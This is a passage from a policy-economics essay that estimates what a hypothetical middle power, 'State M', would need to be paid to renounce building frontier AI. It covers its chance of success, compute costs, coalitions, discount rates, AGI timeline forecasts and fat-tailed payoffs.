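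Being able to switch between American suppliers protects a buyer from a dispute over one company, but not from a US government decision that affects them all. In the same month, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. Open models are safer in this respect, because a state that has downloaded one can keep running it even if a foreign government orders otherwise. Leicht objects that open models are usually a generation behind and that nobody has promised to keep releasing them. In *Import Imperatives*, he suggests that European allies could jointly keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a fallback. Some renunciation treaties would rule this out, but a payer could reduce its payment by letting State M keep a developer just below the frontier.

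A better contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped anyone in June, since the order overrode what the company had agreed with its customers. Secure access would also need a promise from the American government. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", and an Emirati official quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) said such partners should take part in the process rather than have the controls imposed on them. But when Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

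American courts might offer some protection. For years the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating a chatbot's reply as a release of the underlying technology is a considerable stretch. One customer sued on 23 June, eleven days after the models became unavailable. That is a long time during a cyberattack, and a foreign ministry can't assume that a court would act faster next time.

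A buyer can also make itself hard to cut off. The Netherlands gets a seat in negotiations on chip controls because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A country that hosts many of the data centres used by American AI companies would have some leverage too. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then find other partners.

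A state that owns a frontier model still depends on other countries. State M's developer would need imported chips, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules cover some semiconductor equipment made in other countries. The state could keep running the chips it had, so ownership would still protect it from a sudden shutdown, but it couldn't stay at the frontier for long without new ones. The security premium should therefore equal how much ownership reduces expected losses, compared with the best mix of suppliers, open models and agreements the state could arrange without it. This measure leaves out the fear of outright domination, which may be too large to estimate this way.

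A state can use money to buy part of this protection, including local data centres and a fallback developer, but not frontier AI from suppliers whose governments have forbidden the sale. If the compensation is more access instead, the provider could later withdraw it, as Dennis and colleagues pointed out. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that past benefit-sharing schemes in health and space rarely reduced imbalances of power.

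### Prestige

Governments rarely admit to spending billions for prestige, so most of the useful evidence comes from other technologies. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, compares three explanations. The security model holds that a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens it. The domestic politics model holds that scientists, officers or politicians push for the bomb because the programme serves their own interests. The norms model holds that the bomb is a symbol of a modern and important country, like a national airline.

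Each explanation calls for different compensation. If State M wants frontier AI because it fears a neighbour, a negotiator should offer protection. If the head of the national laboratory is behind the policy, a generous budget for other research might be enough. Prestige is the main thing to replace only under the norms model, and even when a minister talks of national greatness, the laboratory's lobbying may be the real reason for the policy.

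Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) argues that states, like people, sometimes buy expensive things because they are expensive, which makes prestige hard to replace cheaply. Her examples include space programmes and costly weapons that the buyers don't need and can't maintain, as well as a fighter aircraft that put buyers off by being too cheap. If frontier AI works the same way, rising costs could make a national programme more attractive to a government that wants status. Gilady's approach also suggests a way to estimate what a state pays for prestige, by subtracting the cost of the cheapest equivalent service and the value of any security and industrial benefits from what the state spends on its own system. National AI budgets would supply the spending figure, but the remainder would include waste as well as prestige.

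Another honour could replace a frontier programme as a source of prestige if it were visible, costly and rare. State M might, for example, host the treaty's inspectorate or lead a large international science project. A payment to its treasury would carry no honour by itself and might look like a bribe. Offering the same honour to forty countries would make it worth less to each.

Renouncing a technology can also become honourable in itself. Sagan thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made it honourable for Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Keeping them would have grouped Ukraine with France and China before the treaty, but with Iraq and North Korea by the 1990s. No comparable norm exists for frontier AI, so the first states to renounce it would give up more prestige than later ones.

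Economists have tried to price national pride by asking people what they would pay for it. Germans surveyed about hosting the 2006 football World Cup valued it at an average of about €4 each before the tournament and about €10 afterwards. If State M had 25 million people and each would pay $10 for the pride of having a national frontier model, the total would be $250 million, around 1% of the $22 billion in industrial profits. The State M figures are illustrative.

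That gives a sense of scale but not a price, because the German answers more than doubled within months and most people have a clearer idea of a World Cup than of a frontier model. A survey about renunciation should also ask how much people would need to be paid to give the model up, since they usually name much larger sums in answer to that question. Even then, the survey would measure what prestige is worth to citizens, while the decision to sign is made by a government that may care about prestige far more than they do.

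## How likely is the state to reach the frontier at all?

The prices so far are based on the assumption that any attempt to build succeeds. Few governments could count on that, so let q be the chance that State M's attempt reaches the frontier. State M spends $60 billion whether or not the attempt succeeds, and a failed attempt brings it nothing. As before, we use illustrative figures of a 0.2 chance that frontier AI proves decisive and a $400 billion gain from owning it if it does. The right to build is then worth 0.2 × (400q − 60) billion dollars, or zero if that is negative.

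| Chance of success (q) | $68 billion multiplied by q | What the right is actually worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| 0.5 | $34 billion | $28 billion |
| 0.25 | $17 billion | $8 billion |
| 0.15 | $10.2 billion | $0 |
| 0.05 | $3.4 billion | $0 |

Halving q halves State M's expected gain from an attempt but doesn't change the $60 billion cost. When q is 0.15, the expected gain equals the cost. If q is any lower, State M wouldn't make an attempt even after learning that frontier AI was decisive, so it loses nothing by giving up the right to try.

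The 0.2 chance that frontier AI is decisive only scales the price, because State M learns whether this is true before it spends anything. By contrast, it learns whether its engineers can succeed only after it has paid for the attempt.

An attempt is worth making only if q exceeds the cost of the attempt divided by the gain from success. If building cost $120 billion, q would have to exceed 0.3. A ministry has to estimate the cost and the chance of success together, because a cheaper attempt is less likely to work.

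### What an attempt costs in 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading American developers used in December 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs and progress, measures this capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
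| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's chips drew 1.9 gigawatts, about three times as much as a year earlier. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so State M's whole $60 billion budget would build about 1.6 gigawatts and leave nothing for researchers. Renting would spread the cost, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 alone. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. At that rate State M's budget would last about eighteen months, and Anthropic's spending is quadrupling every year.

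Enough chips exist for another frontier developer. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100s, more than three times what those five developers used in December. Most of it is outside State M, though. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of world capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. In the October 2025 data it uses, the G7 countries other than the United States together have the equivalent of 79,000 H100s.

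Such counts miss a lot. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that the dataset behind a similar breakdown covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. But even if the true figure were ten times 79,000, it would be less than half of what OpenAI used.

Money and chips don't guarantee that a state will reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think companies like Meta have struggled to get there, despite their computing power, partly because they lack enough leading researchers.

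### The record so far

No developer outside the United States and China has reached the frontier, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026). It treats France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power falls below its frontier threshold. By the same standard, the Korean, Japanese, Indian and Gulf programmes have not reached the frontier either.

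Mistral is the strongest European contender. In late 2025 Negele and colleagues put its most advanced model 6–12 months behind the best American and Chinese ones. That model scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Claude Opus 4.1, and it cost more to use than DeepSeek's model. The commercial gap was far wider. Mistral's projected revenue for 2025 was $60 million, while OpenAI was already earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by June.

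The Gulf states have better access to money and energy. Under an agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year from 2025, which over a few years would be enough for a frontier developer. But the supply depends on American permission, and the deal commits the UAE to American security standards. India's programme focuses on building domestic computing capacity. A speaker quoted in Dataquest's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* thought the programme might be under-resourced and recommended a joint project.

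China's experience shows how hard it is to catch up, even with far more resources than State M has. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months. But Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March.

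These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. That gap is small relative to the leading models' scores of over 150, but it corresponds to about four months of progress. Claims based on a developer's own tests need more caution. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it published 35 benchmark results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them.

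The open-weight lag also raises the standard for success. If State M spent $60 billion and ended up six months behind, its model would often be worse than one it could have downloaded for free. It would do better in some fields where open-weight models lag further, such as cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at 6–7 months in October.

### Putting a number on q

Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude probability from this record by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the actual results. If Mistral, Cohere and the Korean, Japanese, Indian and Gulf programmes count as six attempts without a success, the next attempt has a 1/8 chance. More money might improve that chance, but State M is a couple of years behind the leaders, further behind than Mistral is.

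A ministry could also estimate the chance of clearing each hurdle separately and multiply the results. Suppose, for illustration, that State M has a 0.6 chance of keeping its supply of chips, then a 0.5 chance of recruiting enough leading researchers, then a 0.5 chance that they catch up. Although State M has at least an even chance at each hurdle, q is only 0.15, and at that value the right to build is worth nothing.

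Neither method is precise enough to tell 0.05 from 0.15. But at today's costs, an analyst would have to be optimistic about nearly every hurdle to put q well above the threshold for a middle-sized state acting alone. Such a state should be willing to renounce frontier AI for almost nothing, although a payer might have its own reasons to offer more.

Published assessments also tend to be pessimistic, though most use words rather than probabilities. Chatham House wrote in February that no middle power could feasibly compete with the scale of American and Chinese spending. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls middle powers' chances of winning a race to superintelligence "slim". That conclusion rests on the assumption that AI will automate the main bottlenecks in AI research, so whoever has the best AI will also improve it fastest and keep extending their lead. If progress stalls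 before then, the model is much less useful for predicting how countries will rank.

### Could a coalition do it?

In February 2026, Anton Leicht thought the question was settled, and *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball 2026) advised middle powers to compete at adopting frontier AI instead of building it. After the Fable suspension in June, Leicht took building it more seriously. He thought a coalition might reach the frontier, but still thought no single middle power could, because private capital markets outside the United States are too shallow and no government could fund the project alone.

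In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Leicht guessed that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. This cost exceeds the $400 billion State M would gain, so on these figures going alone would not be worth the cost even if success were certain.

Leicht proposes that members pay their full contributions on the first day, with no refunds, to a company run like an American AI developer. He considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the realistic founding members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring talent and a strong position in the chip supply chain, but he doubts they would risk their relations with Washington.

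He sees several ways for the project to fail:

- Treasuries would have to fund it with no clear way of getting the money back.
- The United States could block exports of the chips, and Nvidia has few to spare anyway.
- American companies could withhold their coding agents, which frontier developers now rely on for much of their engineering.
- Washington could retaliate through tariffs, or by withdrawing intelligence or military support.
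- It could also buy off members one at a time, for example by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls.

The coalition would have some leverage, because American chip production depends on Dutch lithography machines and on Japanese and Korean suppliers. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj proposes using this leverage to secure access to American models first, and building a frontier model only if that fails. Leicht prefers a similar bargain, in which allies host data centres in return for guaranteed access. He thinks a frontier project probably won't happen, and he expects a six-month delay in starting one to add at least $100 billion to its cost.

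Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that "bridge powers" can feasibly produce frontier models by pooling their resources, and note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Many of those researchers already work for American companies, however, so a coalition would still have to recruit them.

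Their conclusion assumes that the coalition could keep buying American chips and that better methods would let it reach the frontier without matching the leaders' spending. The planned European "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, or about 500,000 in all, which is a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary. Brookings agrees that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending; five US technology companies are expected to invest over $700 billion in 2026. So to reach the frontier, the coalition would need a discovery, or at least unusually good research decisions, as well as political unity.

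A coalition can still change State M's price. Suppose State M contributes $60 billion of the $500 billion, the coalition has a 0.3 chance of success, and State M gets the full $400 billion because every member can run its own copy of the model. Membership is then worth 0.2 × (120 − 60), or $12 billion. If the coalition has only a one-in-ten chance of forming, the right to join is worth $1.2 billion today (all figures are illustrative). The value is proportional to the chance of forming because State M keeps its money if the project never starts. A state that could never succeed alone may therefore want payment for a promise not to join others.

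### When a low q still has a price

State M can choose how much to spend, and q depends on the amount. If $60 billion buys a 0.1 chance, the right to make that attempt is worthless. But if $120 billion buys a 0.4 chance, the right is worth 0.2 × (160 − 120), or $8 billion. The ministry should use whichever budget gives the highest value, provided the treasury could raise the money.

State M can also stop early. Suppose it can tell whether the attempt will succeed after spending the first $10 billion. With q at 0.15, it then expects to gain 0.2 × (0.15 × 350 − 10), or $8.5 billion, where the $350 billion is the prize minus the remaining cost. This estimate is probably too high, because success with a small model doesn't guarantee success at frontier scale. But the 0.15 threshold applies only if State M must commit the whole budget before it learns anything about its chances.

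Followers may also be able to copy the leaders cheaply. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went on the final training of released models. Much of the rest went on finding out what works. A follower could learn some of that from publications, rumours or the leaders' models, and should then be able to spend a larger share of its computing budget on final training.

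The two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu examined give mixed evidence on whether copying lowers costs. MiniMax spent about 23% on final training, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai spent about 12%, much like OpenAI. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. If copying did halve State M's cost to $30 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.075. But copying works only while the leaders' models are available to study, and the Fable suspension showed how quickly they can become unavailable.

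An attempt that falls short of the frontier may still be worth something. Abecassis and colleagues expect a near-frontier project to improve members' productivity, military strength and bargaining position. *Against Comparative Advantage* and Leicht both say a less advanced model could be useful as a fallback. If State M had a 0.15 chance of full success and a 0.5 chance of a near-frontier model worth $100 billion, its right to build would be worth $10 billion instead of nothing.

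That $100 billion is hard to justify while open models are only about four months behind the frontier. Leicht adds that a model that trails the frontier doesn't help in the case that worries governments most, where a lead of a few months grows into a lasting advantage. A near-frontier model is worth much more if foreign developers stop releasing open ones.

All these calculations use the true q, but State M will bargain using its own estimate. Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Their beliefs also affect the price. If State M's real chance is 0.1 but its ministers believe it is 0.4, they will refuse anything below $20 billion for a right that is worth nothing. Ministers are quite likely to make this mistake,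 because the people best placed to advise them on q often run the national programme.

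## How do beliefs about AGI timelines change the price?

Ministers can be as wrong about when frontier AI will matter as about their country's chance of building it. In the estimates so far, a dollar in ten years is worth the same as a dollar today, but a finance ministry could invest today's dollar and have more in ten years.

The present value of an amount X that arrives in t years is

PV = X × e^(−rt)

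where r is the yearly discount rate, compounded continuously, and e is about 2.718. Let r be 5%, and let t be the time until State M learns whether frontier AI is decisive and, if it is, builds it. State M's right to build is worth $68 billion at that moment if success is certain. Today it is worth $58.5 billion if the moment is three years away and $41.2 billion if it is ten years away. (All State M figures are still illustrative.)

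A state that is certain to succeed is in effect a leader. A laggard needs time to catch up, so its chance of success, q, also depends on t. Let q be 0.5 if the laggard has ten years and 0.2 if it has three. Both values are generous for a middle-sized state acting alone. As before, a 0.5 chance makes its right to build worth $28 billion, or $17.0 billion today if the moment is ten years away. A 0.2 chance makes it worth $4 billion, or $3.4 billion today if the moment is three years away.

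Shorter timelines therefore raise a leader's price and can lower a laggard's. If a breakthrough convinced everyone that the decisive moment was three years away instead of ten, the leader would ask for $17 billion more and the laggard for nearly $14 billion less. The laggard's price falls only if losing those years greatly reduces its chance of success. If that chance were still above about 0.4 with three years to go, its price would rise too.

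### Where the discount rate comes from

Economists often derive r from the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + γg

Here g is the expected growth rate of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. δ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, including for the chance that they won't live to enjoy it. If δ is 1%, γ is 2 and growth is 2%, r is 5%.

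Faster expected growth makes later money less valuable, because it will go to richer people. If State M expected 5% growth, r would be 11%, and the leader's price with ten years to go would fall from $41.2 billion to $22.6 billion. A yearly chance of catastrophe raises δ. If each year brought a 2% chance of a disaster that made the prize worthless, r would be 7% and the price would be $33.8 billion. This adjustment applies only to disasters that would happen whether or not State M signed.

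If AGI makes the economy grow by 30% a year after it arrives, that growth is no reason to discount the years before its arrival at a higher rate. The calculation also treats the $400 billion as a fixed sum. If the gain from ownership instead grew in step with the economy and γ were 1, the two effects of growth would cancel out and State M would discount at δ alone.

### What interest rates say about AI

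The Ramsey rule implies that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should already be high if investors expect AGI soon. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops this into a test, considering both AI that raises world growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich or to die soon, so either prospect should raise real rates. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

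To check whether growth expectations move interest rates, they used yields on inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of growth and inflation from a dataset covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 17%, far above anything in recent experience. But expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in how rates changed, so rates also depend on many other things.

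Their evidence on extinction is thinner because it comes mostly from individuals. For instance, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They found little research on how whole populations respond to a higher risk of death.

Real interest rates over thirty to fifty years were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument. The three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that this counted against explosive growth arriving soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in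 interest rates.

The test also has trouble detecting moderate probabilities. A 20% chance that a dollar in thirty years will be worthless, because everyone is either rich or dead, adds only about 0.7 percentage points to a thirty-year interest rate. The bond market could therefore look fairly normal even if investors gave a radical outcome the same 20% chance that State M gives to frontier AI being decisive.

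Other economists doubt that rates have to rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there is more than one kind of economic growth. The kind could matter. Chow and colleagues accept that if growth keeps bringing new goods that people want, an extra dollar may stay valuable and rates needn't rise. Caleb Maresca has a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer.

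Bond prices have tended to move in the opposite direction to the one expected. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Investors may have become less worried about extreme outcomes or more pessimistic about their own consumption, or the safe-bond explanation may be right. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is correct.

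Even the direction in which yields move depends on which model releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median release of an open-weight model, and that including these releases makes the cumulative effect hard to distinguish from zero. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that estimates of the natural real rate, the level expected once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the days around AI news, however, these estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

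So a ministry can't infer an AGI date from the bond market, but it can use the market to find current interest rates. At 2.75%, the leader's price would be $62.6 billion if AGI were three years away and $51.7 billion if it were ten, so timing would matter less than it does at 5%. But State M would probably pay more than the United States to borrow. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that rapid AI growth elsewhere could raise interest rates worldwide, including in states that are slow to adopt the technology, which would give those states an extra reason to prefer cash now.

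### Politicians discount more steeply

A government may know the right discount rate and still use a different one, since the people who sign a treaty may not be in office when its costs arrive. If State M's prime minister has a 15% yearly chance of losing office and cares only about what happens before then, that chance adds to r just as a risk of catastrophe does, raising it from 5% to 20% a year. When the decisive moment is ten years away, State M's right to build is then worth $9.2 billion to the prime minister, though it is worth $41.2 billion to the country.

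A payer could therefore get a bargain by paying early, while the current government can still spend the money. The next government might feel cheated and try to get out of the deal. Short horizons don't always lower the price, though. A prime minister who can open a national AI laboratory before the election gets the credit immediately and may want compensation for losing it, even if the laboratory has no chance of reaching the frontier.

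### What the forecasters expect

Published forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group said its forecasts had become slightly shorter again. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gave the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group reserves the term AGI for a later milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

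A panel surveyed in April and May 2026 for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. The survey defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

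Forecasters on Metaculus are in between. In July 2026, the site's question list showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question has stricter criteria, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car.

The next table uses each median as the date of State M's decisive moment, counts time from the start of 2027, and applies a 5% discount rate. The laggard's q rises steadily with the time available, passing 0.2 at three years and levelling off at 0.5 at ten years. The prices are illustrative.

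| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Leader's price | Laggard's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | $63.1 billion | $0 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | $51.0 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | $25.0 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | $21.5 billion | $8.9 billion |

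The leader's price is nearly three times as high in the first row as in the last. The laggard's price peaks in between, at $17.0 billion with ten years to go, when the laggard has time to catch up but doesn't have to wait too long for the prize.

The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown governments might impose. The expert panel may underestimate the pace of progress. It expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026, but a model passed three hours before the survey closed. Forecasters also change their minds. FutureSearch notes that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026. A shift of eighteen months changes a leader's price by about 8%, which could upset a treaty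 that takes a year to negotiate.

A ministry that can't choose between forecasts should average the prices, not the dates. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in three years or 23, the leader's average price is $40.0 billion, while the price at the average date of 13 years is $35.5 billion. The laggard's average price is $6.2 billion, but its price at the average date is $14.6 billion, because it would be well prepared at that date.

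### When the two sides disagree

Differences of this size can make a deal possible. Suppose State M is a leader whose abstention would be worth $50 billion to the payer at the decisive moment. Each side discounts its own figure according to when it expects that moment to come.

| | State M expects 3 years | State M expects 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Payer expects 3 years | M wants $58.5 billion, payer's limit is $43.0 billion: no deal | M wants $21.5 billion, payer's limit is $43.0 billion: deal |
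| Payer expects 23 years | M wants $58.5 billion, payer's limit is $15.8 billion: no deal | M wants $21.5 billion, payer's limit is $15.8 billion: no deal |

The payer and State M can agree on a price only if the payer expects AGI soon and State M expects it late. If they shared a forecast, early or late, no price would be acceptable to both.

But the offer itself is evidence about AGI timelines. If a coalition with access to the best laboratories offers $30 billion for something State M thought was worth $21.5 billion, its ministers will wonder what the coalition knows. They should refuse the $30 billion once they think there is more than a 23% chance that the payer's three-year forecast is right. Above about 58%, the least State M should accept exceeds the most the payer would give, so no price would suit both.

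The payer has less reason to hide its forecast from a laggard. Convincing the laggard that AGI is three years away instead of 23 would cut the laggard's price from $8.9 billion to $3.4 billion, so the laggard should be suspicious of a short forecast from the payer.

The payer could also promise the leader money that is due only if AGI hasn't arrived by a set date. If State M is sure that AGI is 23 years away, it would accept $36 billion payable in ten years on condition that AGI hasn't arrived by then. A payer that is sure AGI will arrive in three years would expect to pay nothing. The two would first need to agree on a definition of AGI, and State M would have to trust the payer to admit that AGI hadn't arrived.

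### What a two-year pause costs

If the decisive moment is ten years away, a leader can pause for two years and lose almost nothing, because it will still be ready in time. A laggard whose rivals carry on loses two years of catching up. Its q falls from 0.5 to about 0.41, and its price for the pause is $4.2 billion, a quarter of what its right to build is worth.

If the decisive moment is eighteen months away, it falls inside the two-year pause. If whoever is ahead at that point keeps the lead permanently, the leader gives up its whole option, worth $63.1 billion, by agreeing to the pause. If latecomers can still catch up, and the benefits arrive evenly over twenty years, the leader loses only six months of benefits, at an expected cost of about $2 billion. For a laggard with three years to go, the pause lowers q to about 0.11. An attempt isn't worth making at that level, so the pause costs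 the laggard the entire $3.4 billion.

If an early lead is permanent, a leader's price for the pause is roughly $65 billion multiplied by the chance that the decisive moment falls within those two years. A government should ask for about $3 billion if it puts this chance at 5%, and about $26 billion if it puts it at 40%.

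## Can a finite payment match a payoff that may be vast?

So far, the most State M could gain from owning frontier AI has been $400 billion. If AGI could make a country hundreds of times richer, that is far too little, and a short argument suggests that no sum would be enough:

1. The payoff from owning AGI has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.
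2. The expected payoff is therefore enormous, or has no finite value at all.
3. A state shouldn't sell something for less than its expected value, so no finite package can compensate it for renouncing.

This argument fails when the payoff is wealth, mainly because a country that is already rich gains little from more money. A similar argument about losses is much harder to answer.

### How fat is the tail?

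The standard fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a gain larger than x is (x₀/x)^k. Here x₀ is the smallest possible gain, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. Suppose State M would gain at least $20 billion from ownership. (All State M figures are again illustrative.)

| k | Chance of gaining over $400 billion | Average gain if $100 trillion is the maximum | Average gain if $100,000 trillion is the maximum | Average gain with no maximum |
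|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 | 5% | $170 billion | $308 billion | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 22% | $1.4 trillion | $45 trillion | Infinite |

When k is 2, the average is a modest $40 billion, so a fat tail doesn't guarantee an enormous expected payoff. When k is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless the gain has a limit. There surely is a limit, but nobody knows how high it is, and when k is 0.5 the average depends almost entirely on it.

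We have no past AGIs from which to estimate k, and the nearest substitute, forecasts of economic growth, varies widely. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, which for State M would be $11–16 billion a year by the end of the decade. A Goldman Sachs estimate cited in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) is 7% over ten years. According to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), such estimates tend to be conservative because they rely on historical data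 that mostly lump AI together with other information technology.

More recent surveys cover much stronger AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year among economists, AI-company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public alike, compared with official and private baselines of 1.7% to 2.0%. The economists surveyed gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, their median forecast for growth by 2050 was 3.5%. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

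Economists who expect slow gains often point to "weak links", the tasks that still need people and hold back everything else. If software makes up 2% of an economy with weak links, unlimited free software makes the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built this idea into a model fitted to American data. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in their results output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than they allow, and predicts at least 30%.

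Growth is usually called "explosive" if it reaches 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) found that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can effectively replace human labour in most or all tasks, though regulation might prevent it. So the dispute is largely about whether and how soon AI can do the tasks that are hardest to automate.

| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 25 years | Years until it is 1,000 times larger |
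|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.9 times | 280 |
| 3.5% | 2.4 times | 201 |
| 5.3% | 3.6 times | 134 |
| 13% | 21 times | 57 |
| 30% | 706 times | 26 |

A minister who gives even a 1% chance to a few decades of 30% annual growth has to take a thousandfold increase in wealth seriously. Disagreement among forecasters doesn't, however, prove that the distribution of payoffs has a fat tail.

### What a thousandfold rise is worth

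If State M's consumption has a 1% chance of rising a thousandfold and otherwise stays the same, how large a guaranteed rise would be equally good?

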